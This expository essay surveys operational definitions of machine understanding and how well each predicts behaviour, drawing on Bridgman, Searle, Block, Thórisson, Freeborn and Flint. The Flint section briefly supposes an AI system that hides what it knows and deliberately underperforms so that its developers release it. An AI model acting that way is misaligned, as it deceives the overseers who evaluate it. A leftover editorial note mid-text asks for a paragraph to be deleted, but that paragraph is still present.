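# Operational definitions of understanding in artificial agents, and what they predict about behaviour

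## What is an operational definition of understanding?

An operational definition of understanding specifies an observation or procedure for deciding whether a system understands something. Most people who say that a program "understands" English or chess have no such procedure in mind, and they don't need one for ordinary conversation. They need one when they want to rely on the claim, for instance to let a program advise patients or to predict what a robot will do in a building it has never entered. *Machine understanding* (Chen, Grimm et al., 2026), a review that draws on philosophy, psychology and computer science, points out that people often discover the limits of an AI system only after it has failed in use, in healthcare or legal work. A usable definition would let them discover those limits earlier and make clear which predictions about the system's behaviour follow from saying that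 it understands. Rival definitions differ mainly over whether understanding consists in what a system can do or in what it has inside.

### An agent in nine rooms

A delivery robot in a small building can illustrate most of the terms. The building has nine rooms, arranged three by three and numbered like the keys of a telephone, with a door between each pair of neighbouring rooms. There is a charger in room 9. The robot's camera detects the colour of the walls, and its motors can move it north, south, east or west. The robot is an agent, a system that receives observations from an environment and chooses actions that affect it. The building is the environment, and the robot's position at a given moment is part of the environment's state.

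Rooms 2 and 8 both have grey walls, so a single look is not always enough to determine where the robot is. Its history, the record of what it has seen and done so far, usually is enough. A policy is the rule that maps this history, and the goal if there is one, to the next action. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, writes it as π(a | h, g), the probability that the agent takes action a given history h and goal g. A goal is an outcome to bring about, such as reaching room 9 before the battery runs out. In this example, an engineer sets the goal. An observer can also attribute a goal to a system from its behaviour alone. People do this when they adopt what the philosopher Daniel Dennett called the intentional stance and predict a system's behaviour by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires.

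A policy determines what the robot does next, while a world model predicts what would happen if the robot took a given action. In similar notation, the world model is p(s′ | s, a), the probability that the environment moves from state s to state s′ after action a. If the door between rooms 3 and 6 sticks one time in ten, an accurate model of a move south from room 3 assigns probability 0.9 to reaching room 6 and 0.1 to staying in room 3.

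Researchers also use "world model" for many other things. Zhu lists predictive models of dynamics, video generators, learned simulators, and models that produce future observations and actions together. Zhu adds that even a policy can implicitly contain a model of the world. Chen and colleagues cite a stricter usage from cognitive science, which requires a world model to preserve the structure of what it models and to affect behaviour. They also note a looser usage, in which the term is little more than praise for a program's predictions.

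A world model here means information in an agent, or recoverable from it, that predicts how the environment changes, including in response to the agent's actions. The agent doesn't need a separate component that serves as a map, as long as someone could extract the predictions. But a program that predicts the next frame of security footage and cannot represent what would happen if a robot turned east instead does not have a world model in this sense.

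Suppose two robots both travel from room 1 to the charger through rooms 2, 3 and 6. The first stores a list with one move for each room, while the second stores a floor plan and works out its route from that. On an ordinary day, they look the same to an observer. If someone locks the door between rooms 3 and 6, the first robot keeps pushing against it. The second turns back once its sensors register the locked door, and goes through rooms 2 and 5. A definition of understanding should let us decide whether the first robot understood the building before the door was locked, and explain why.

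### What makes a definition operational

The idea of settling such questions by procedure comes from physics. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009), the Harvard physicist Percy Bridgman produced pressures so high that every existing gauge broke down, so he had to ask how he could know what pressure he had reached. In 1927 he declared that a concept means nothing more than the set of operations used to measure it. His main example was length. People measure a table with a ruler and the distance to the moon by timing light, and Bridgman held that these are, strictly, two concepts. He allowed them one name only because the two methods give the same numbers where both apply.

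Psychologists took the idea further than he liked. Edward Tolman, who studied how rats solve problems, operationalised hunger as the time since the last feeding because he needed something he could set and record. Tolman did not deny that hunger is a feeling.

If a definition like Tolman's is taken as the whole meaning of the word, nobody can ask whether the clock is a good measure of hunger, because hunger is defined as what the clock shows. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, the philosopher Ned Block (1981) raises the same problem with defining intelligence as passing the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a machine and a person and tries to tell which is which. Under that definition the test cannot be wrong, so it makes no sense to ask whether a machine that passed is really intelligent, or whether one that failed did so for some reason unrelated to intelligence.

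Later psychologists used operational definitions in a more modest way that is worth adopting. According to Uljana Feest, whose account the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy follows, scientists who offer an operational definition specify their use of a term partially and provisionally, by stating which observations they will accept as signs of the thing. Such a definition can turn out to be a bad one and need revising, for example if a robot passes the test for understanding a building and then drives down the stairwell.

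Bridgman's worry about applying a measure in a new domain still holds, even though his theory has lost support. A bar exam is a reasonable test of legal understanding in law graduates because people who score well tend to have relevant knowledge and be able to handle cases that weren't on the exam. Chen and colleagues observe that GPT-4, a language model (a program trained to predict text) that OpenAI released in 2023, scored within the top 10% on the bar exam. The same exam may indicate something different in GPT-4, so whether its score comes with the same further abilities is a separate empirical question.

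### Who understands what

Chen and colleagues put the question "Does it understand?" in the form "Does S understand T?", where S is a system and T is the target of understanding. They insist that anyone who makes a claim about understanding specify both.

T is the easier to overlook. "The robot understands the building" could refer to the floor plan, the habits of the people who work there, or what the deliveries are for. If the robot copes with one locked door, that is evidence that it understands this building's floor plan, weak evidence that it understands buildings in general, and no evidence that it understands the deliveries.

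S can vary just as much. The review distinguishes a base system (a general technique or design), a trained system (one particular product of training, frozen), an embedded system (a trained system with access to resources such as the internet or a person's instructions) and a distributed system (the whole ensemble, treated as one unit). Suppose the delivery robot never gets stuck because it has a radio link to a dispatcher who can see every door on a screen. The robot with its radio can handle locked doors, and so can the robot and dispatcher as a unit, but predicting how the robot will do alone when the radio fails requires different evidence. The same difficulty arises with commercial AI products, many of which route each request to one of several models under a single name. An outsider may then be able to make claims only about the product as a whole.

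A definition should also allow for degrees of understanding. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, the philosopher John Searle (1980) reports that he understands stories in English, less well in French, still less well in German, and not at all in Chinese. He thinks an argument about machines needs only the clear cases at either end, but most of the difficulty in predicting behaviour comes from the cases in between.

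### Two programs for falling objects

Chen and colleagues illustrate the central disagreement with two imaginary programs that predict how far an object falls in a given time. LOOK-UP holds a table of the distances observed after one second, two seconds and so on. EQUATION computes the distance from Newtonian laws as d = ½ × g × t², where d is the distance, t is the time and g is the acceleration due to gravity, about 9.8 metres per second squared. On one assessment, LOOK-UP answers 83% of the inputs correctly and EQUATION 76%. EQUATION does worse because its formula leaves out air resistance, which affected the observations in LOOK-UP's table.

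Two scientists accept these figures and draw opposite conclusions. Dr Benchmark thinks performance on the assessment is all or part of what understanding is, and so concludes that LOOK-UP understands falling objects more deeply. Dr Decode treats the score as indirect evidence and looks at what produces the answers. EQUATION captures how distance depends on time, while LOOK-UP's table contains that dependence at best implicitly, so Dr Decode ranks EQUATION higher. Running the assessment again will not settle their disagreement, because they already agree on what the result will be.

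Dr Decode holds a model-based account, on which understanding consists in what a system represents or computes internally, while Dr Benchmark holds an ability-based account, on which it consists in what the system can do. The ability-based account is less crude than Dr Benchmark makes it look, because its defenders can require success on cases outside the table. They would then also rank EQUATION above LOOK-UP, without having to inspect either program. At 2.5 seconds, for example, EQUATION returns 30.6 metres, while LOOK-UP returns nothing if its table only has entries for whole seconds.

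A great deal in that test depends on which new cases the examiner picks and how strictly she marks them. A slightly better table, which averaged the two neighbouring entries, would answer 31.9 metres (ignoring air resistance), and a lenient examiner would accept the four per cent error. Averaging wouldn't help with cases well beyond the last entry. The examiner can hardly choose good cases without some idea of how a program might be getting its answers. Chen and colleagues themselves raise the possibility that the two accounts converge in practice for this reason.

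We can also predict different things about the two programs. LOOK-UP's 83% is a reason to trust it on times in its table, while EQUATION's formula is a reason to trust it on any time, provided that air resistance is negligible. The formula is useless for a feather dropped from a tower, and a high score on steel balls would not have shown that.

Both accounts have difficulties. An ability-based account has to infer an ability from a finite record of successes. If EQUATION does well with objects in a vacuum, it might understand falling objects in general, or only medium-sized objects falling in a vacuum. Kristinn Thórisson's four tests of understanding are one attempt to specify which abilities to look for. Performance can also overstate ability, as when developers tune a system to a well-known benchmark, or understate it. Block therefore distinguishes a disposition, which is a set of conditionals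 of the form "given this input, that output", from a capacity, which adds a condition on the system's internal state, such as a charged battery. The robot with a flat battery has lost its disposition to reach room 9 but kept its capacity to do so. Block notes that a machine might likewise have the capacity to act intelligently but lack the disposition, because it believes that doing so is against its interest. Anyone who tests an ability has to make sure that the enabling conditions hold, so the test already depends on a fact about the system's internal state.

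A model-based account must specify which internal properties count and how to detect them, and Chen and colleagues warn that existing techniques apply under limited conditions and can be unreliable. Another problem is idle knowledge, which an agent holds but does not use. They imagine a person who regularly misapplies Newton's law of gravitation, although researchers find information corresponding to the law in her brain. Few would say she understands it. A robot could also have a perfect floor plan in memory that its steering program never uses. It has a world model in the sense defined above, because the plan can be recovered from its memory, but it still bumps into the locked door. A world model helps predict what an agent will do only to the extent that the agent's policy uses it. Hybrid accounts address this problem by requiring both the right internals and the right performance.

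One can add two further requirements to either account. The first is causal history. In an example from Chen and colleagues, an AI therapist has learned about a patient, Alex, over many sessions, but sessions with another woman, Alex B., would have left the program in exactly the same internal state. Some people want to say that the program understands Alex but not Alex B., whom it has never met. The requirement can therefore change whether we say the program understands someone without changing what we predict it will do, because a program in the same state will respond to the same words in the same way, whichever woman types them. Causal history helps predict behaviour more indirectly, as evidence of what a system is likely to have learned.

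The second is subjective experience. For example, perhaps nobody understands grief without having felt it. There is no accepted way to measure experience, so this requirement cannot currently be part of an operational definition, whatever its philosophical merits.

### The Chinese room

Searle aimed his Chinese room argument at programs by Roger Schank and colleagues at Yale that answered questions about simple stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying. When asked whether the man ate the hamburger, the program could answer "no" although the story never says so, and some researchers concluded that it literally understood the story.

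Searle imagines himself locked in a room with Chinese writing, which he cannot read, and a set of rules in English for matching the symbols by shape and handing others back. The people outside treat what he hands back as answers to questions about a story. In time his answers become indistinguishable from those of a native speaker, but he still understands no Chinese. Since he has everything that a computer following the same rules would have, Searle concludes that running a program is never sufficient for understanding. His argument counts against behavioural tests of understanding and against any model-based account that describes the right internals in purely computational terms.

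The usual answer, the systems reply, is that the man is only a part, and that the whole system of man, rules and paper understands. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument*, the charge is that the example directs attention to the wrong agent, which in the terms used above is a mistake about S. Searle responds by having the man memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. The man then contains the whole system and still does not understand, so Searle concludes that nothing in him does either. Defenders of the reply reject that last step, and some say that two subsystems now share one head. Searle answers that the English subsystem knows that "hamburger" refers to hamburgers, while the Chinese one knows only which squiggle follows which. He accuses his opponents of begging the question, though they could make the same charge against him.

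An operational definition helps somewhat here by specifying the test. The man cannot say in English what the Chinese story was about, but the room answers correctly when asked in Chinese. These results do not conflict, because they come from tests of two systems, or of one system through two channels. Searle cares most about knowing what the words mean, and he set up the example so that no question in Chinese can detect that this knowledge is missing. Anyone who defines understanding by such questions has to leave out this knowledge, and should admit it. The omission does not affect predictions of how the room will answer the next question in Chinese. It would matter for predicting what the man will do when he has to act on what he has read, such as a notice in Chinese that the building is on fire.

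### Block's look-up machine

Block's argument is narrower, but it is a stronger objection here. He uses "intelligence" to mean having thought or reason at all, and he argues against the best ability-based definition he can construct, which defines intelligence as the capacity to respond sensibly to any sequence of remarks.

Only finitely many conversations are short enough to type in an hour. Block imagines programmers listing all of those in which one party's contributions are sensible throughout. When a judge types a sentence, the machine finds the listed conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the second line. After the judge replies, the machine narrows the list to conversations that begin with those three lines and types a fourth line from one of them. It can converse sensibly for the full hour on any subject, but the programmers supplied all the wit, and Block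 writes that the machine has "the intelligence of a toaster". Testing LOOK-UP at 2.5 seconds exposed it because that case was missing from its table. Block's machine has no missing cases, so the test on new cases that rescued the ability-based account can't be applied to it.

The main reply to Block is that his machine could not exist. Block's own calculation starts from the psychologist George Miller's estimate of 10^30 grammatical twenty-word sentences and supposes that 10^15 of them make sense. An hour's talk needs perhaps a hundred sentences, which gives 10^1500 strings, more than there are particles in the universe. Block answers that logical possibility is enough, because the definition was supposed to state what intelligence is. One could amend the definition to require that the sensible answers come from a process that avoids an exponential search. Block replies that this concedes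 his point, because it places a condition on internal processing. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, an article whose subtitle calls Block's argument unsound, attributes the machine's fault to its linguistic behaviour rather than its inner workings.

Block's example seems decisive against a behavioural definition meant to state what understanding is, because behaviour alone does not settle whether a system understands.

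[Correction: the last paragraph above came out garbled. Please delete it; the section continues from here with its replacement.]

Block's example is a serious objection to definitions that reduce understanding to behaviour, but a much weaker one to definitions that treat behaviour as evidence of understanding. No memory holds 10^1500 entries, so a system that converses sensibly for an hour on any topic the judge chooses must be doing something other than retrieving whole conversations. The test doesn't show what else it is doing. Block suggests that a modest set of stored conversations and some verbal tricks might match an ordinary person, who gets bored and loses track of the conversation.

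The size of the domain therefore determines how much a test of ability can rule out, and the robot's building is very small. It has nine rooms and twelve doors, which can be locked or unlocked in 4,096 combinations. A table with one entry for every combination, starting room and different destination room has 294,912 entries, which fit on a cheap memory chip. A robot with this table and a sensor that reports the state of all twelve doors would always take the best available route, whichever doors were locked. No test inside the building could distinguish it from the robot with the floor plan, so a tester would have to examine the robot's internal workings or add a tenth room.

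## Which abilities show that an agent understands something?

Even if their deliveries look the same, a tester might be able to tell the robot with the table from the robot with the floor plan by asking for something else, such as a drawing of the building or the reason the robot turned back at room 3. *About Understanding* (Thórisson, Kremelberg and colleagues, 2016) generalises this idea. It defines understanding by the models an agent has, and proposes four tests of how good the agent's models of something are. The agent has to predict the thing, achieve goals with it, explain it and re-create it.

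### Elements, relations and models

The definition starts from a phenomenon, which can be any process, event or state of affairs. A phenomenon consists of elements and the relations between them. In a central heating system, the elements include the boiler, the pump, the radiators and the thermostat. Some relations are causal, such as the thermostat switching the boiler on when the hall gets colder than the set temperature. Others connect parts to wholes, such as a valve to its radiator. The system also has relations to things outside it, such as the weather, the gas supply and the people in the house, and a technician who didn't know these would understand the system itself but not why it costs so much to run in January.

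An agent's models of a phenomenon are information structures that it can use to explain, predict, re-create or make plans about the phenomenon. How well the agent understands the phenomenon depends on how many of the phenomenon's elements its models represent (completeness) and how correctly they represent the relevant ones (accuracy). Both come in degrees, so there is no sharp line between understanding and not understanding. Agents also cannot always be ranked. If one has a rough model of a whole heating system and another has a precise model of only the boiler, the definition does not determine which understands the heating better.

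### Four tests of a heating system

Thórisson and colleagues call prediction the crudest evidence of understanding, because an agent can often predict from correlations alone. For example, the pipes in a house may knock when hot water enters them, a few minutes before the radiators feel warm. A program that detects the knocking can predict warm radiators very well without any information about the boiler.

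That program can't help someone warm the bedroom, because hitting the pipes with a hammer produces the noise without the heat. To achieve a goal, an agent has to know which variables affect which others, and how to change them using something it controls, in this case the dial in the hall. Achieving goals is therefore better evidence of understanding than prediction is. But success also depends on things that have little to do with heating, such as whether a robot's gripper can turn the dial, so Thórisson and colleagues prefer to ask the agent for a plan, which someone can then carry out to test it.

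A plan can work even though the model behind it is false. Many boilers are either on or off, so a higher thermostat setting doesn't heat the house any faster. A woman who thinks the dial works like a tap might turn it to 30 degrees at six in the morning and have a warm bedroom by seven, although 21 would have warmed it just as quickly. Because people and machines can reach goals through such "hacks" and "back doors", the scheme ranks explanation higher still. If an examiner asked her why the bedroom warmed up just as fast on the day her husband chose 21, she couldn't explain it by thinking of the dial as a tap.

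Thórisson and colleagues call the ability to re-create a phenomenon "perhaps the strongest" evidence of understanding it, citing the physicist Richard Feynman's remark that he did not understand what he could not create. A model counts as a re-creation if it is detailed enough to reproduce the phenomenon's defining features. For example, an examiner might give an agent electric heaters, a thermometer and a switch, and ask it to build something that keeps a room at 20 degrees. An agent that had learned only that hot water warms rooms could do nothing with these parts. An agent with a model of the feedback, in which the room's temperature turns the heat on and off, could use them to build the system.

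The ranking of the four tests has exceptions. An astronomer can explain an eclipse but cannot cause one. A factory worker can assemble a thermostat from a diagram without knowing what it is for. Some predictions are also demanding. To predict how hanging a wet towel over the thermostat will affect the bedroom, an agent needs the same causal knowledge that it would need to control the heating. It seems safer to rely on the recommendation to use all four tests than on their order.

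### Why no ability is itself understanding

Thórisson and colleagues treat these abilities as evidence about the agent's models, not as understanding itself, so their account is model-based even though the tests all concern performance. Thórisson and Kremelberg argue in *Do Machines Understand?* that an agent can complete a task without understanding it, like the man in Searle's Chinese room, or fail at a task it understands, like a heating engineer with a broken wrist. They add that if doing a task were the same as understanding it, the word "understanding" would be unnecessary, and researchers could just build machines that do the task.

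In practice the account still depends on abilities, because it defines a model by what an agent can use it for. A structure that an agent could use for none of the four purposes would not be a model of the heating system. The distinction between the model and the abilities still matters, because it allows for a test result to be wrong.

Thórisson and Kremelberg also agree with Searle that his Chinese room does not understand Chinese. Their reason is that the room's rules came ready-made, and neither the man nor the system as a whole ever checked them against experience. If the system had acquired its rules by itself and kept correcting them, they would credit it with the beginnings of understanding. They also compare two systems that differ only in whether they can keep learning, and reserve "true" understanding for the one that can. Under the 2016 definition, which lacks this requirement,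 two agents with equally good models of a heating system understand it equally well, whether or not either can still learn. The ability to learn does affect what they will do when the heating system changes, for instance when the owner replaces the boiler with a heat pump.

### How to set the tests

*Evaluating Understanding*, a 2017 workshop paper by Bieger and Thórisson, describes how to construct the tests for an electronic adder. The circuit takes three inputs, each 0 or 1, and outputs their sum as a two-digit binary number. Bieger and Thórisson add delays between the components so that the agent also has to reason about time. An adder suits the purpose because an examiner can list all its variables and draw every causal connection between them.

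To test prediction, the examiner gives the agent some facts of the form "this variable had this value at this time", then others with the value or the time left blank. The agent has to predict what the output will be at a given time, or when, if ever, it will reach a given value. It returns its possible answers with a confidence for each. It should be right whenever the facts cover all the causes of what it has to predict. Even an agent with perfect models is less certain when it reasons from effects back to causes, because any one of the three inputs could have produced a sum of 1. Bieger and Thórisson want separate questions about each part of the circuit, because the examiner can't tell from a wrong final sum which part the agent failed to understand. She can learn just as little from a correct sum, since without the delays the agent could look it up in a table with eight rows.

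In their example of a goal test, all variables start at 0, and the agent has to bring one variable to 1 before time 10 while keeping another at 0 throughout. It controls two inputs and can only observe the third. With certain delays, an opponent who controls the third input could make the task impossible, so the examiner has to rule that out before counting a failure against the agent.

To explain a result, the agent has to identify the variables responsible for it, at the level of detail the examiner asks for. A printout of everything the agent has stored does not count. For example, an AND gate outputs 1 only when both its inputs are 1. If one input has been on all along and the other has just come on, a good explanation of the output mentions the one that has just come on. To test re-creation, the examiner might give the agent one AND gate and three NOT gates and ask it to build an OR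 gate, which outputs 1 if at least one input is 1. A NOT gate swaps 0 and 1, so the agent can invert both inputs, feed them into the AND gate and invert the result.

The outcome is a map of what the agent understands, with no formula for turning it into a single score. Bieger and Thórisson acknowledge that the examiner must understand the phenomenon well. This requirement is easy to meet for adders and heating systems, but it is a serious limitation when people want an agent's help with something they don't yet understand.

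### The agent that learned to give interviews

The theory came with a working system called AERA, a software architecture whose agents start from a small "seed" of goals and basic sensations and build models from what they observe. The simplest models link two variables as cause and effect. An agent runs its models forwards to predict what will happen next, scores them by how accurate the predictions are, and runs them backwards from a goal to find a plan.

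For 20 hours, an AERA agent called S1 observed two people conducting TV-style interviews about recycling. According to the project's website, OpenAERA, it received their movements from sensors and their words from off-the-shelf speech recognition software. *Autonomous acquisition of natural language* (Nivel, Thórisson and colleagues, 2014) reports that S1 learned to use a vocabulary of 100 words in many sentence formats. S1's designers gave it no grammar, but they did give it the high-level goals of interviewer and interviewee and a small ontology, a list of the basic kinds of things it would encounter.

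S1 then took part in more than 20 minutes of interviews with people. It took turns, pointed at objects, worked out what "it" and "that" referred to, and kept to the time limit. Thórisson and colleagues found four minor grammatical errors in its 73 utterances and no other mistakes. One of its questions was "Which releases more greenhouse gases when produced, a plastic bottle or a glass bottle?" Asking this is not evidence that S1 understood greenhouse gases, because the study tested its understanding of interviews.

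They consider prediction and goal achievement clearly demonstrated, and explanation and re-creation only partially. They count explanation as partly demonstrated because anyone can read in S1's models which variables it treats as causes of others. This does not meet the standard that Bieger and Thórisson set the following year, because a readable store of models does not answer a particular question. The results also come from the kinds of exchange that S1 had already observed. They support a prediction that S1 would conduct another interview about recycling competently, but provide very little basis for predicting how it would conduct an interview on a different subject.

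### Freeborn's account

Thórisson and colleagues contrasted AERA's readable models with artificial neural networks. They thought nobody could map a neural network's internal workings onto the things the network deals with. Most current AI systems are neural networks trained by deep learning. They contain up to billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, which training changes bit by bit until the outputs fit the data. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (Freeborn, 2026) offers a definition of understanding that can apply to these systems and to people.

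On this account, an agent systematically understands a property of a target system when it meets four conditions. Part of the agent works as an adequate model of the target. The model tracks the property without memorising it. Stable links, which Freeborn calls bridge principles, connect the model to the target. Finally, the agent can use the model to derive the property, at least approximately.

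Suppose a network predicts the temperature of a bedroom an hour ahead. The bridge principles include the thermometers that turn temperatures into numbers and the rule for reading the network's output as degrees Celsius. These principles must be fixed in advance and operate automatically. Otherwise an observer could look at the results and then find a reading of the numbers that makes the network right. So if anything understands the bedroom's temperature, it is usually the network together with its sensors and decoding rules. The same reasoning applies to the delivery robot with the table. An engineer might reconstruct the floor plan from the robot's stored routes, but the robot gets no credit for that unless it can do the reconstruction itself.

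Freeborn separates tracking from memorising by means of compression. Let L(D) be the length of a plain listing of the data D, L(H) the length of a hypothesis H, and L(D | H) the length of whatever one still has to write down about the data once H is given. The hypothesis has captured a regularity only if

L(H) + L(D | H) < L(D).

A formula for how a house cools, plus a list of small corrections, is much shorter than a year of temperature readings. A table like LOOK-UP's compresses nothing, because it grows with every reading. This use of compression comes from Dennett's notion of a real pattern, which can be described more briefly than by a full list and supports prediction.

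A network can also compress its data by using the wrong regularity, so there is a robustness test too. When features that don't affect the property change, the agent's prediction should stay roughly the same. The program that listens to the pipes fails this test once a plumber fixes them firmly to the wall, because the knocking stops but the radiators stay just as warm. However, it fails only if the examiner thinks to test it with silent pipes, and Freeborn accepts that which changes count as irrelevant depends on the examiner's interests. The agent's accuracy must also be checked, since a program that always answered "20 degrees" would pass the robustness test.

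Freeborn deliberately makes these conditions less demanding than the four tests. The agent need not plan, explain or build anything, and he leaves knowledge of causes to a possible extension of the account. An agent could therefore understand the bedroom's temperature in his sense without knowing how to change it. Understanding of this kind is a reason to trust the agent's forecasts, but not to let it control the dial.

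### A network that learned to add

Freeborn's clearest example is a small network trained to add two whole numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after dividing the sum by 113, so that 110 plus 5 gives 2. He trained it on a random 60% of the 12,769 possible pairs and kept the rest for testing. The network soon got nearly all the training pairs right but kept failing on the test pairs. After many more training steps, its accuracy on the test pairs rose sharply to nearly 100%.

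A memorised table would not have helped with the test pairs, so the late rise suggests that the network had acquired a rule. To check this, Freeborn examined the network's scores for each of the 113 possible answers to every pair. If the network was following the right rule, the scores should depend only on the sum of the two numbers. Breaking the table of scores down into waves should then yield a few strong frequencies and little else, and it did. This pattern describes only the network's outputs, but Neel Nanda and colleagues had earlier traced the internal steps in a similar network and found that it added by combining rotations, much as one adds hours on a clock face.

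The network's training included weight decay, a penalty on large parameter values that favours simpler solutions, and without it such a network goes on memorising. The task also had a simple rule to find. Freeborn thinks that such favourable conditions are often missing. His "fractured understanding hypothesis" is that deep learning systems track real regularities, but typically as a patchwork of local rules with few principles that hold throughout. A flexible network can fit its training data with a great many different patchworks. Because training proceeds by small improvements, the network is likely to arrive at one of these first, and once the errors are small, training puts little pressure on it to reorganise.

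If Freeborn is right, the variables inside a network will often differ from the ones a person would choose, and information that belongs together will be scattered across the network. Some of its rules will exploit coincidences in the training data. A small change in the input can move the network from one patch to the next, changing its answer abruptly even though nothing relevant in the world has changed. For an example in larger systems, Freeborn cites Nikankin and colleagues (2025), who found that language models did arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics" rather than by recalling memorised sums or applying the general rule.

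His own examples give more support to the claim that the understanding is real than to the claim that it is usually fractured. The adding network learned a general rule, and he interprets published experiments on the board game Othello as showing that a network keeps track of the board. The evidence of fracture comes largely from other people's studies, and he says that applying his account to language models would need separate treatment. The hypothesis can also be made to fit almost any mixture of successes and failures after the fact. Predicting a failure would require knowing in advance where a patch ends, which an average test score doesn't reveal.

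### Passing without understanding

Bieger and Thórisson concede that a system without understanding could pass some of their tests, but they think it unlikely that one could pass all four. That is plausible if each trick works on only one test, as listening to the pipes does. But a single source can sometimes supply answers for all four. A heating manual, for example, contains typical temperatures, operating instructions, explanations of common faults and a wiring diagram, so a program that had stored it could do fairly well on every test as long as the examiner asked only about the standard system. It would be better to ask about situations that no manual covers, much as Bieger and Thórisson suggest asking someone who can play tennis how she would play it in microgravity.

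Blaha, Abrams and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Is a Process*, also distrust any single pass mark. They mention image classifiers that change their answer when someone adds a tiny amount of noise to a picture. They advise looking for failures and then probing them, as a teacher does by asking a pupil to show the working behind a wrong answer. This also helps with prediction, because the failures indicate roughly where the agent will stop succeeding.

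More controversially, they hold that people can establish a machine's understanding only through natural language. Bieger and Thórisson also accept explanations in a formal language, or even a demonstration. For example, a heating controller that closes the curtains to keep the sun off the thermostat demonstrates that it treats sunlight on the thermostat as the cause of the cold bedroom.

Natural language also makes explanation easier to fake. Bieger and Thórisson wrote in 2017 that virtually no AI system could explain things the way people do. Language models can now explain central heating, after training on large amounts of text in which people explained it. If an engineer connected one to a heating controller that works from a lookup table, the model would give the owner of the house excellent explanations but have no influence on the boiler.

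Anyone judging an agent's explanation should test the predictions that follow from it. For example, an agent might say that the bedroom stayed cold because sunlight warmed the thermostat, which switched the boiler off too early. If this is true, shading the thermostat should make the bedroom warmer. The agent may not use what it knows, even if its explanation is true, so the judge should also check whether its plans for sunny days differ from its plans for cloudy ones.

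### How much accuracy is enough?

Thórisson and colleagues say that a proper assessment requires all four abilities "to some minimum extent", but they don't specify the minimum. Completeness is hard to express as a number, because a boiler can be counted as one element or two hundred. Freeborn's standard is more practical, requiring the model to be adequate for the agent's intended use. An error of one degree hardly matters in a bedroom, but it might matter in a store room full of vaccines. The same program can therefore count as understanding the temperature for one purpose and not for another.

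The remedy is to state the purpose as part of the claim. For example, a program's makers could replace the claim that it understands the heating system with the claim that it predicts the bedroom temperature an hour ahead to within one degree, at any dial setting, when it is between −10 and 15 degrees outside. Anyone with two thermometers could check this over a winter. The claim would not cover a pump failure unless the makers had tested that too.

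## Can knowledge be recognised from the physical state of a system?

All of these tests rely on something the agent does, and an agent with a reason to look ignorant could fail them on purpose. The independent researcher Alex Flint therefore looked for a definition that needs no cooperation from the agent. In a series of posts, *The accumulation of knowledge* (2021), he asks what it means, at the level of physics, for knowledge to accumulate in a particular region of a closed physical system. He tried four definitions and found counterexamples to all of them, though some are much better than others.

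### Why leave the agent out?

In the opening post, *Problems facing a correspondence theory of knowledge* (2021), Flint describes a closed shipping container with plants, animals and computers inside. Someone points to one part and claims that knowledge is accumulating there. Flint wants a definition of knowledge that can test this claim without knowing in advance which things are agents or how they store what they know. The definition should also work in Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to a fixed rule, where nobody has labelled anything as an agent. Words like "agent" and "computer" can appear in the definition only if someone first defines them in physical terms.

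Flint's motive is AI safety, although he wasn't trying to build a practical detector. Because training sets a system's parameters automatically, developers often don't know what it has learned. Suppose the owner of a robot vacuum cleaner found that it had built a sophisticated model of human psychology. She might want to switch it off, whether or not it had ever acted on the model. Flint is particularly concerned about a system that learns how its developers train it and then gives whatever answers will get it released. Questioning such a system wouldn't reveal what it knows. Offering it bets wouldn't either, because it might accept losses now to seem less intelligent.

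He uses "knowledge" to mean information that an entity could readily act on, and admits that this may stretch the word. Knowledge in this sense is close to a world model that the agent's policy can use.

### Resemblance between map and territory

On Flint's simplest definition, knowledge accumulates in a region when the region increasingly resembles the territory around it. This fits a sailor drawing a chart, because the lines on the paper come to match the coast as he works. Anyone could check the match by comparing positions on the paper with positions on the ground.

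If the sailor keeps his chart as a file on a computer, it no longer resembles the coast. The electrical charges in the computer's memory are not laid out in the shape of the coast, and someone who didn't know the file format could study a snapshot of them without finding a map. The memory may resemble the coast under some decoding rule, but if any rule is allowed, almost any complicated object resembles almost anything. This is why Freeborn requires fixed links between a model and its target. The counterexample succeeds, and it suggests looking at more than one snapshot.

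### Mutual information

Mutual information measures how much the state of one thing reveals about the state of another, whatever form the information takes. It depends on entropy, written H, which is roughly the number of yes-or-no questions one needs on average to find out what state something is in. The unit is the bit. The mutual information between X and Y is

I(X; Y) = H(X) + H(Y) − H(X, Y),

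where H(X, Y) is the entropy of the two taken together.

If a woman tosses two fair coins separately, each has an entropy of 1 bit and the pair has an entropy of 2 bits, so the mutual information is 1 + 1 − 2 = 0 bits. If she instead tosses one coin and lays the other down to match it, each coin still has an entropy of 1 bit, but the pair now has an entropy of only 1 bit because either coin determines the other. The mutual information is then 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 bit. If she lays the second coin down wrongly one time in ten, the pair has an entropy of about 1.47 bits and the mutual information drops to about 0.53 bits.

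A computer with a camera in the shipping container might search for a particular object and record its location. Flint imagines repeating this many times with the object in different places. If there are 16 equally likely places and the computer always records the right one, the mutual information between the computer and the rest of the container rises by 4 bits, whatever file format the computer uses for the record.

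The light that reaches the camera also hits the computer's metal case, where it disturbs electrons and leaves microscopic traces of the object's position. Flint's more dramatic example is a rock orbiting the Earth. Light reflected from the Earth keeps altering the rock's surface, so the rock acquires an enormous amount of mutual information with human affairs, but nobody would call this knowledge.

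Several readers tried to defend the definition. One compared the traces to a code. Suppose two coins are tossed separately, and a third is placed heads up if they match and tails up if they don't. The third coin gives no information about the first unless you have also seen the second, because the first is equally likely to be heads or tails whichever way the third lies. In the same way, the rock's surface depends on sunlight and its own heat as well as on the Earth, and anyone who doesn't know about those influences can recover very little about human affairs from it.

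This reply is good if the question is whether the rock carries information about a particular fact, such as a ship's location. But Flint's definition compares a region with its whole environment, and the third coin carries a full bit of information about the first two taken together. The rock can therefore have high mutual information with its surroundings while carrying almost no information about us.

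The reply also shows a problem with trying to recognise knowledge from physical state alone. Mutual information depends on a probability distribution, which the physical state of the container does not supply. Flint recognises that a single snapshot isn't enough and suggests building the distribution from many simulations, but someone still has to decide what varies between them. If the object is in the same place in every simulation, the mutual information between its position and the computer's state is zero, even if the computer finds the object.

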